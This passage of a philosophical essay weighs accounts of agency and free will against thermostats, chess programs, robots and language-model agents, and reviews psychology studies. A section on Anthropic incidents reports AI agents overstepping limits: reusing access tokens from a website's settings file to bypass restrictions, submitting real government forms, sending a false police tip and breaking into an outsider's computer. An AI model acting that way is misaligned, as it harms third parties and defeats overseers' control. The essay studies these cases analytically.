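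The measure is harder to apply when a system changes its environment. For example, a woman might write a shopping list and then follow it. If we treat the list as part of her environment, we can predict her purchases from it, so she appears to have little autonomy even though she wrote the list. Ay and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history when a system fully controls its environment, and including that history when the system has no influence on its environment. Most people and machines fall in between, so before applying the measure we have to decide whether to credit the system or its environment.

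*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* applied these measures to programs that learn from rewards and found that the results matched an intuitive understanding of autonomy. This agreement is encouraging but weak support, because we also intuitively think the blinking lamp has no autonomy.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, asks whether internal structure should count when measuring a system's autonomy. She compared many measures on simple artificial agents evolved in simulation to solve a navigation task. The successful agents had developed different internal networks, so she could separate measures that reflect the task and the agent's behaviour from those that reflect how the agent works inside. Only the second kind could distinguish a program that compares moves from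 one that looks up the same moves in a table.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) assesses agency using only behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a system mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that one explanation often works better. Physics easily predicts the curve of a falling stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the curve's shape. The agent explanation works better for AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

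To make this exact, Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable a system's behaviour is under each kind of explanation. They treat both as equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covers all rules that select a move based on the last move and the kind of square in front. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes an optimal step towards it. In the table, a lower number means the triangle's path was more probable under that hypothesis.

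| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Detour to a balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the straight path and about 98,000 to 1 for the detour, even though the triangle took 66 steps on the detour when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all was strong evidence of a goal. The result therefore measures how confident we can be that something is an agent, not how much agency it has.

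Whether we judge the triangle to be an agent or a device also depends on which kinds of agent we consider. In one run, it headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. If we allow agents to change goals, the agent hypothesis is strongly favoured, but if they must keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that we can treat as an agent. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because a description of its mechanism ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating") is about as simple as a description of its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The comparison is fair, but neither description bears on the ability to refrain from acting.

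### Measuring from somewhere

All these results depend on earlier choices: which sensors to include, how many steps to allow, what counts as the environment and which hypotheses to compare. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They adapt the account by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions and claim that we can judge each of them only relative to a frame of reference:

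- **Boundary:** a person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** whether a part of a system originates its own action depends on which variables we include in the causal model.
- **Goal:** even a broken thermostat that always gives 20 degrees could have the goal of giving 20 degrees, so we need a principle for excluding empty goals.
- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

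Abel and colleagues are right that anyone who measures agency should state these choices. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that some systems have two plausible frames, not that every system does or that all frames are equally good. One could describe a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock, but this would not help us predict anything about it. Abel and colleagues mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible way to select frames, and they leave a formal proof of their claim to future work.

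In physics, a train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the platform. Once we choose, the speed is a matter of fact, and there are rules for converting between the two measurements. Nobody has yet supplied rules for converting between frames of agency.

### The thermostat and the chess program

The measures can rank two systems in opposite orders even when we state every choice we make in applying them. Take a thermostat in a cold room and a deterministic chess program that searches for good moves. To measure empowerment, we allow each system one action and assume that the thermostat can sense whether the heating has been on, and that the program can see the board after its move. To measure autonomy, we assume that only the present temperature or position affects what each system does next.

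| Measure | Thermostat | Chess program, first move | Chess program, only one legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Autonomy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Agent or device | About even | Agent | Agent, judging by the whole game |

The last row applies the reasoning about AlphaGo to chess. That reasoning always makes the chess program a better candidate for agency than the thermostat. Empowerment ranks the program above the thermostat on the first move, but below it when the program has only one legal reply to a check. The autonomy measure gives both the same score, which is lower than the blinking lamp's.

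Only the program's position on the board differs between the second and third columns. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in their paper on plasticity, where a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even if the same person is driving with the same plans.

Conversely, two very different programs can have the same empowerment. A program that always plays the first legal move on its list has 4.32 bits at the start of the game, just as the searching program does. The two programs have equal empowerment in every position, because the rules of chess give both the same moves.

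## Applying the tests to chess programs, robots and language-model agents

We can't tell whether a chess program chooses among its legal moves just by counting them. List, McCarthy and a group of researchers mostly at the AI company DeepMind have each proposed a way to judge whether a machine chooses, and they disagree about the chess program.

### List's three conditions

List asks whether AI systems can have free will, but his conditions for it are close to the definition of agency considered here. A system has free will if it meets all three:

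- **Intentional agency:** it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The second condition is the ability to act otherwise. The third is a version of initiation, close to Davidson's causal theory.

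List explains causal control with the example of a committee vote, in which he intends to vote yes and raises his arm. His intention controls the action if he would not have raised his arm without it, and if, with it, he would still have raised his arm in slightly different circumstances. The exact pattern of firing in his neurons does not meet the first condition, because if the pattern had been slightly different, he would probably have had the same intention and raised his arm anyway.

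The condition of alternative possibilities is less demanding than it may seem. Martin Luther supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. Dennett treats this as a free choice without alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List also thinks a choice can be predictable. For example, List's friends know he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he could still order wine. So an engineer who can predict a program's next move has not shown the program has no choice.

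List judges whether a system meets the conditions by looking at how we explain its behaviour, but his test has changed. In a draft from late 2024, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent with choices and control. By March 2025, he required only that we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way and that the agent explanation be better than explanations without choice. He kept the newer wording in the abstract of the final version that August.

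The new rule is more lenient. Under the old one, a single workable mechanical explanation disqualified a system. That would have included people, if neuroscientists ever explained everything people do without mentioning choices. Under the new rule, people would keep their free will as long as the explanation in terms of choices was still the better one. List added in 2025 that a good agent explanation may be only evidence of a capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. On that reading, a system could have the capacity even if nobody needed to mention it to explain the system's behaviour.

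### Why List and McCarthy disagree about chess

In both versions, List concludes that the chess computer does not have free will. We could describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. This description includes no options or choices, and List thinks it explains the computer's behaviour equally well.

We probably can't eliminate choice from the description of a chess program by giving a rule that assigns a move to each position. Written as a table, the rule would need more than 10^40 lines, one for each possible position. We can state it briefly by saying that the program moves to whichever position has the highest score, but this description again includes options and a comparison between them. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scores to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice.

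This concession matters more under List's 2025 rule. In 2024 he could exclude a chess computer if some mechanical description of it was available, however clumsy. Now the mechanical description must be at least as good as the one in terms of goals, and which is better depends on what we want from it. An engineer who runs the code will predict the move exactly. A spectator who knows nothing about the code can still predict that a strong program will take an undefended queen, because it is trying to win. List therefore needs a standard for comparing explanations before he can exclude the chess computer.

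McCarthy attributed no free will to a car, a lot to a person and a little to a chess program, because the program considers alternatives. He did not ask whether we have to describe the program this way.

McCarthy and List therefore agree on the facts about the chess computer but disagree about whether free will depends on a system's internal process or on our need for a certain explanation. Suppose someone replaced the program's search with a complete table of the same moves. McCarthy would have to say that the new program lacks even the small degree of free will he granted the old one, because it considers no options. List would not have to change his verdict, because the two programs behave identically. Conversely, a system might be so complicated that we could understand it only as an agent, even though it never compared options internally. List's rule would favour calling that system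 free, but McCarthy's would not.

Under the definition considered here, agency is a capacity, so it depends on the process that produces behaviour, and our explanations of the behaviour are evidence about that process. This favours McCarthy's view. His modest verdict also helps, because a plain yes or no would make the chess computer look like either a person or a car.

McCarthy cared about degrees of free will because he wanted to know what more of it would do for a program. He guessed that a program would need a richer structure of choices to play as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a millionth of the computation. For example, it might prefer a position because a rook had an open file, without turning this into a number. He also expected human-level AI systems to need almost as much free will as people have, even to be useful servants.

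### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. This test does not require inspecting the system's internal process or comparing rival explanations of its behaviour. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit passes, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

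In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves as it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The researchers can now change where the cheese usually is or what the ice does:

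| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Ice reverses 75% of moves | 70% | 30% |

An agent that wants cheese should switch to the left in both altered situations. The last row is more revealing because the cheese is still usually on the right. A creature that just headed towards the smell of cheese would keep choosing right, and would usually slip away from the cheese. Only a creature that responds to the effects of its choices would learn to choose left in order to end up on the right.

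The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change, for instance over many trials. If the researchers altered the ice just once, after the mouse had settled into a habit, its failure to adapt would show nothing.

Kenton and colleagues compare their test with the approach in *Agents and Devices*, where Orseau and colleagues ask how well a goal explains what a system actually did. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach may count a rock as an agent, because the rock's position is ideal for a goal it does not have. The approach also has little basis for judging a system that can do only two things, such as a thermostat, because any description of its behaviour is already short. Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a borderline case.

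Under the new test, the thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat responds to the temperature but not to the effects of its own switching, so a compatibilist has another way to exclude it.

A bacterium probably fails in the same way. If its tails pushed it away from food instead of towards it, it would starve, although later generations might evolve differently. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent because it maintains itself, so the two accounts differ here.

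### Robots that have stopped learning

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known that the heater would cool the room. This is true, but the designers do all the adapting, and the thermostat adds no more to their ability to refrain than a hammer adds to a carpenter's.

Reinforcement learning is a more interesting case. A program tries out actions, receives rewards for some of them and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Suppose engineers train a robot to steer down a corridor. If they cross the wires to its left and right wheels before training, it will learn to steer with them crossed, but if they cross them after training, when the program no longer changes, it will drive into the wall. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but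 usually not the finished program. No person does the adapting, so the training process has a better claim to agency than the thermostat and its designers taken together.

Oddly, this verdict implies that the robot stops being an agent if the engineers switch off its learning on Friday evening, although on Monday it makes exactly the movements it would have made on Friday. Some people with brain damage cannot form lasting memories either, and nobody thinks they have stopped acting. Unlike the robot, such a person can be told that the left-hand tap now runs hot, and she will use it accordingly for the next minute. Kenton and colleagues mention that words are an easy way to inform people of a change in what their actions do. A frozen program fails the test if no input could inform it of such a change, so freezing alone does not determine whether it passes.

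The searching chess program falls between the two. If the rules changed so that a player who captured a piece lost one in return, an ordinary program would go on capturing, because its programmers built the old rules into it. But if they wrote it to read the rules from a file, we could give it the new ones and its search would produce different moves. A program that always plays the first legal move, or one that looks up its moves in a table, would not take the losses into account even then. The test can therefore distinguish a program that searches from one that copies the searching program's moves from a table, even where the two play identically under the normal rules.

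Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, are more generous to simple machines. They list seven capacities:

1. representing the surroundings, oneself and one's possible behaviours
2. having goals
3. estimating the value of each behaviour
4. selecting a behaviour and starting it
5. planning and monitoring
6. learning from surprises
7. doing all this without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of the features of agency. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a few. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, sets off from time to time to check for dust, and turns itself on or off as the dust level varies. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva and the cleaner "some title to being an agent", because they are quite unlike a dust particle that drafts blow around the room.

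The vacuum cleaner does better than a self-driving car on initiation because nobody has to send it out each time. If a certain amount of dust always starts it, it does no better than a thermostat on refraining. None of the seven capacities is explicitly an ability to refrain, although the first four together come close to the comparison of alternatives that McCarthy looked for. A cleaner that weighed the dust against the noise it would make while someone slept would have those four capacities in a small way.

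Chai and Railton also discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, which Chai and Railton treat as a gain in autonomy. The gain was only in how AlphaZero pursued winning, since it could not choose whether winning mattered. Chai and Railton think most AI agents today have the same limit, because they get their goals from people and are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

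### Voyager and an imaginary drone

According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela applied List's conditions to two agents built on language models. Voyager is a real program that plays the computer game Minecraft, in which players explore, gather materials and build things. "Spitenik" is a fictitious assassin drone with the abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft.

Martela judges that both meet all three conditions: they have goals, they face alternatives, and their intentions guide what they do. He argues that assuming these goals, alternatives and intentions is the only viable way to explain their behaviour. He calls this functional free will, and distinguishes it from consciousness and from any power of intentions to alter physical chains of causes. He thinks currently available agents based on language models have it too.

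Voyager's behaviour is evidence because it could have turned out differently. Spitenik is imaginary and does whatever its inventor decides, so it can show which behaviour would count as free but not that any machine behaves that way. Martela's claim that no other explanation is viable also goes further than List's present rule requires. Engineers can trace how Voyager's program calls the language model, stores the answers and passes commands to the game. That may be a poor way to understand why Voyager went looking for iron, but it is still possible. Martela's case would be stronger if he claimed only that the agent explanation is better.

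A more basic objection concerns the first condition. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", whose words fit the prompt statistically but express no stable beliefs, since a model may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that a system trained only to predict text may still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world is useful for prediction. They think whether it does is largely an empirical question. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found internal representations of places and dates in language models that stayed much the same when the prompt was reworded. This supports the view that models represent facts. Whether a representation of where Paris is counts as a belief depends on whether the model also uses it to guide what it does, so an agent that uses it to plan a route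 is a stronger candidate for having beliefs than a model that only completes sentences.

Kenton and colleagues' test suits language-model agents well, because people can tell them in words that an action's effects have changed. Suppose an agent is about to copy some files, and its user mentions that the copy command on this machine now deletes the originals. If the agent switches to another command, it has responded to a change in what its action would do, without being retrained. It then passes the test within a single session, in the same way that a person does.

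### Whose goals are they?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 critique of List, accepts that AI systems may meet his three conditions and denies that this amounts to free will. It separates three levels:

| Level | What it requires | Today's AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Flexible pursuit of fixed goals without moment-to-moment human control | Yes |
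| Strong free will | Also the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values | No |
| Moral responsibility | Also sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons | No |

The critique draws on the philosopher Robert Kane, who argues that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. On this view, a goal that a developer wrote into a system is not the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it. The critique also claims that revising goals requires consciousness and feelings such as guilt and pride, because something must matter to a being before it can care about values.

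The second level is too high a threshold for agency. A dog can leave a sausage alone even though it does not revise its ultimate goals in light of values, and people do not choose all their own goals either. The threshold is more plausible as a condition for responsibility, which is the critique's main concern. The worry is that if a complex program counts as free, its developers will say that the system made the decision and they did not. But List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so his account gives developers no such excuse.

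The critique also claims that List treats goal-based descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal force. This seems unfair to the 2025 version, in which List accepts that the capacities are real and argues that goals and intentions can be the causes that make the difference.

Other philosophers would deny that language-model agents are agents because they are not alive. List mentions an earlier argument that robots fall short mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", things whose parts exist by means of the whole and for its sake. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly require an agent to sustain itself. This requirement explains why success and failure matter to an organism itself, but not how the organism can refrain from doing anything. A plant's parts also sustain one another, yet a plant in sunlight cannot refrain from photosynthesising. To exclude machines from agency on these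 grounds, one would also have to show that only a self-sustaining thing can refrain.

### Claude on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that the company's language model Claude took on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

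In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It turned to a local government's property map, but its ability to click through web pages was restricted. It found access tokens, codes that let a program use a service, in the settings file that the map's website sends to browsers, and used them to get the data directly from the server. In another test, a model that Anthropic has not released had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the model several times went to the real website and submitted the real form after the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it.

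People at Anthropic started these tasks, so Nyholm would be right that humans initiated the work as a whole. But nobody asked for the tokens or the real form. On the causal theory, Claude started those steps if the goal of finishing the task produced and guided them. In the photograph case, Claude kept the goal and switched to another method when the first failed, which is good evidence that the goal did produce and guide its steps.

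In a third, less straightforward case, Anthropic asked the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This resembles Alvarez's example of a person who presses a button without knowing that it starts a war. Claude started the click, but it submitted the form only in the sense that the click had that effect. The mistake is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude could have obeyed the instruction.

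It is harder to judge whether Claude could have refrained. The first thing to check is whether the test allowed it to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a more serious incident from January 2026. During a hacking exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, making the task impossible. It tried to exit eight times and could not. It then looked for other ways to finish and broke into a computer belonging to someone outside the exercise. Like the man in Locke's locked room, the model could not leave, but staying did not require it to attack anything, so the missing exit doesn't show that it was unable to refrain from the attack.

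The model may have lacked a reason to refrain. During the exercise, it considered in only 1 per cent of the passages of its reasoning that its target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it said 79 per cent of the time that the computer was a target built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise. As with Alvarez's mother at the burning house, we should ask what better information would have changed. The model might have stopped if somebody had told it whose computer it was.

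One incident suggests that some models would change their behaviour when the stakes change, which is the pattern we looked for in the dog with the sausage. Mint reports that in another hacking exercise, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. But this was a single run of a different model on a different task, and nobody repeated the exercise with a target that the model identified as artificial, so it does not show that Mythos 5 would have left the tokens alone.

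The most publicised case is even weaker evidence. While working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. Judging from the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model did not hold back because it had considered nothing that gave it a reason not to send the form.

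To find out whether Claude could have left the tokens alone, researchers could repeat the photograph test with a copy of the map's website and vary two things, with perhaps a hundred runs of each version:

| Version | Instruction not to query the server directly | Button to report that the task cannot be done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

If Claude used the tokens about equally often in all four versions, that would be evidence that it could not hold back in this situation. If it used them much less once the button was there, its earlier persistence would be partly due to having no way to stop. If the instruction made the difference, Claude was able to refrain but had lacked a sufficient reason to. The researchers should also try an irrelevant instruction of the same length, to check that Claude was responding to the content and not just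 to a longer prompt. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not test whether Claude would hold back when it had the option.

Steward would not count a program as an agent whether it was deterministic or partly random, so no result of this experiment would satisfy her. For List, the persistence itself matters. Using tokens from a settings file, going to a real form when the practice copy failed, and shortening web addresses to get past a length limit have almost nothing in common as computer operations, but they are clearly alike if Claude was trying to finish a task and chose to get round an obstacle rather than give up. List's two taxi drivers, who understood the same kind of request, illustrated the same point about people. This is a good explanatory reason to treat Claude as an agent with alternatives,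 but it assumes that Claude could have given up, and the exercise with no exit shows that this assumption has to be checked.

The table compares the accounts on six cases. McCarthy's column gives the amount of free will. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from an account but does not appear in it.

| Case | List | McCarthy | Kenton and colleagues | Barandiaran and colleagues | Steward | Do they disagree? |
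|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | None* | No | No* | No | No |
| Bacterium | No* | None* | No* | Yes | Probably not* | Yes |
| Chess program that searches | No | A little | Only if it can take in new rules* | No* | No | Yes |
| Robot trained by rewards, no longer learning | Depends on how complex it is* | A little, if it compares options* | Usually not | No* | No | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Yes, if explaining it as an agent is better | At least a little, if it compares options* | Yes, if it responds to news about what its actions do* | No* | No | Yes |
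| Adult person | Yes | A lot | Yes | Yes* | Yes | No |

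## How people judge agency in machines

Psychologists and sociologists have studied how people decide whether a machine, such as a language-model agent, acts. Their work can show whether the definition matches the ordinary concept of agency, and when people are likely to misjudge a machine. It can't show which machines are agents, because even a large majority may be wrong about what goes on inside a machine.

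### Cardboard triangles

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard cutouts a short distance between exposures.

They asked 34 women to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman used almost entirely geometric terms, but even she once called the large triangle "he". They told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or bad-tempered. Half of this group thought two men were fighting over a woman.

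The film also shows how people decide what started a movement. When a shape and the door move together, the movement alone doesn't show which is pushing the other. Viewers always thought the shape moved the door, even in a third group of 44 who saw the film backwards. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the fact that the shapes also move on their own elsewhere in the film, whereas the door moves only when a shape is touching it. When one shape hits another, viewers go by the order of events, so those who watched the reversed film saw the small triangle hit the large one.

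These are sensible rules. The experiment with flies in a white drum relied on similar reasoning, since a thing that moves when nothing outside prompts it probably contains the source of the movement. The rules fail here because the film doesn't show the hand that moved the cardboard. Still, probably no viewer believed a triangle could be angry. People can describe something as an agent without believing it is one, as they do with cartoon characters.

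### Partners and opponents

In *Technical Agency in Practice*, Krummheuer (2015) analysed video recordings of people trying out unfamiliar devices. One device was Max, a life-sized figure on a screen in a department store. Max speaks in reply to typed messages. Two visitors, Dave and Sonja, each played a game in which Max had to guess an animal, and Max asked both whether the animal had a mane. Dave didn't understand and typed "pardon?", and Max repeated the question. Sonja turned to the people behind her, got the missing word from them and typed her answer. Dave treated Max as a partner who could clear up a misunderstanding, while Sonja left Max out until she had solved the problem.

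The other device was a walking aid. Rikke, who has a brain injury, kept swaying from side to side in it. Her physiotherapist said it was hard to steer and "a bit alive", and Rikke agreed. In Krummheuer's analysis, they first treated the aid as a participant that should do its part in the walking, and then as an opponent.

Krummheuer concludes that technical agency arises in the interaction rather than being built into a device, and that it can shift from moment to moment. This describes well how people treat devices, but what a device can do need not change when people treat it differently. Sonja did not alter Max's program by turning her back on the screen, and the walking aid could not have refrained from swaying.

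The recordings also show people helping a machine look competent. After Max repeated the question, Dave paused for about two seconds before typing "no". Krummheuer suspects he may still not have understood, but his answer kept the game going. She also describes a study by other researchers in which a toddler offered a piece of toy pizza to a robot that was not working. A teacher moved the robot's body so that it took the pizza, and thanked the toddler on its behalf.

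A machine's agency is harder to judge when it refuses an instruction, because a refusal looks like the ability to act otherwise. *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* argues that people are more likely to see a robot as a living agent with its own desires if it objects to being switched off. But a programmer can make a robot object every time somebody reaches for the switch, and such a robot cannot refrain from objecting.

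Publicity can also influence people's judgments. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups watched videos of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

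People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the result held in a second study with 604 participants nine months later. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings by a similar amount. All the groups were judging the same technology, so surveys of beliefs about language models partly measure how companies and journalists have presented them.

### Choice without a soul

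*Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) concludes from five experiments with 1,596 participants that people understand free will as unconstrained conscious choice. Participants ascribed less free will to agents without a soul, but only because they thought those agents were less able to make conscious decisions. These results are evidence against the idea that people think free will requires a soul. If they did think so, most of them would presumably rule out machines however well the machines chose.

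Work on blame supports the emphasis on choice. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that a general belief in free will has little effect on people's judgments of wrongdoing, but that the wrongdoer's capacity to choose does affect them, as Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014) had found. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Monroe and others on five kinds of wrongdoer. Participants blamed an ordinary human and a cyborg the most, followed by an AI in a human body, a weak-willed human and an advanced robot. They blamed the AI in a human body more than the weak-willed human, as we would expect if choice matters more to them than being human.

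These findings fit a definition based on the ability to act otherwise, but Vonasch and colleagues' participants had *conscious* choice in mind, and the definition does not mention consciousness.

### Robots with and without feeling

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) asked 179 adults to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like people. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these. In the story, a machine named Sal then finds a wallet in a coffee shop and either returns or steals it.

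On a six-point scale, agreement that Sal acted of its own free will averaged 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the non-conscious one. Whether Sal was honest made no difference. Participants were also less willing to say that the non-conscious Sal had decided what to do or was in control of its behaviour. In an earlier experiment, Shepherd varied both consciousness and determinism, and consciousness had the larger effect, although philosophers have argued far more about determinism.

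The difference between the two versions of Sal is large, but its cause is unclear. The non-conscious machine lacked both feeling and conscious deliberation, so participants may have denied that it decided simply because the story seemed to imply that it didn't. People also don't always accept what they read in a story. In another of Shepherd's experiments, a man named Jim punches someone he cannot consciously see, and 40 of the 99 participants who read this version still thought that Jim was aware of throwing the punch.

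Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, tried to find out which aspect of consciousness matters. In their first study, 324 students read about humanoid robots or about people who behaved in the same ways. One robot cried out when a car door closed on its hand, and another hesitated between two breakfast cereals. Participants ascribed less free will to the robots than to the people, but rated the robots near the middle of the scale. Their ratings did not detectably differ between robots that could learn and robots that came fully programmed. This is surprising if people judge agency by how flexibly a thing can act, though a few sentences of description may not be enough to change how they think of robots.

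In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots were conscious or that they only appeared to be. The free-will scale combined eight statements, including that the robots can do otherwise and that what they do is up to them. The conscious robots scored about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The effect was much smaller than Shepherd's, perhaps because Nahmias and colleagues did not say that the non-conscious robots failed to deliberate. Participants thought both kinds of robot were about equally able to reason and reflect.

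When Nahmias and colleagues then took into account how far each participant thought the robots could feel emotions such as fear, guilt and pride, describing the robots as conscious made almost no further difference to how much free will participants attributed to them. Belief that the robots could experience sounds or smells did not explain the effect. This suggests that emotion is what matters to people, but the researchers never varied emotion separately from the rest of consciousness. Thinking of a robot as free might instead have made participants readier to believe that it felt guilty.

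*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, cites Shepherd as showing that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious. "Only" is too strong for averages on a scale, especially since the later study found a difference of a third of a point.

*Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (Astobiza, 2023) asked respondents whether an autonomous car, or a man at the wheel, "acted freely". They ascribed free will more consistently to the man. But the study used a convenience sample of only 25 people from Spain, and Astobiza advises caution.

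### Who chose to rob the bank?

Recent experiments have moved from imaginary humanoids to AI agents that carry out tasks. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses scenarios in which an AI system makes money by hacking into bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to do this. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the method. In the last, the AI decides to seek influence and takes the money for that purpose. Between 52 and 56 people judged each version on scales from 0 to 100.

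| Who chose | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants held the AI more responsible when it chose the method, but no more responsible when it also chose the goal. They therefore gave more weight to who started the steps than to who started the task. Philosophers such as Kane, who require free agents to be the source of their own ultimate ends, would expect the larger change between the second and third rows, where the AI also chooses the goal. The change between the first and second rows may have another explanation, because the user orders a crime in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second.

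When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even where human and AI had done the same thing. A person who receives an order to hack a bank can refuse, and participants may have doubted that an AI could. When the story also included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one. When the researchers described the language model and the agentic component separately, participants saw the agentic component as more of a cause.

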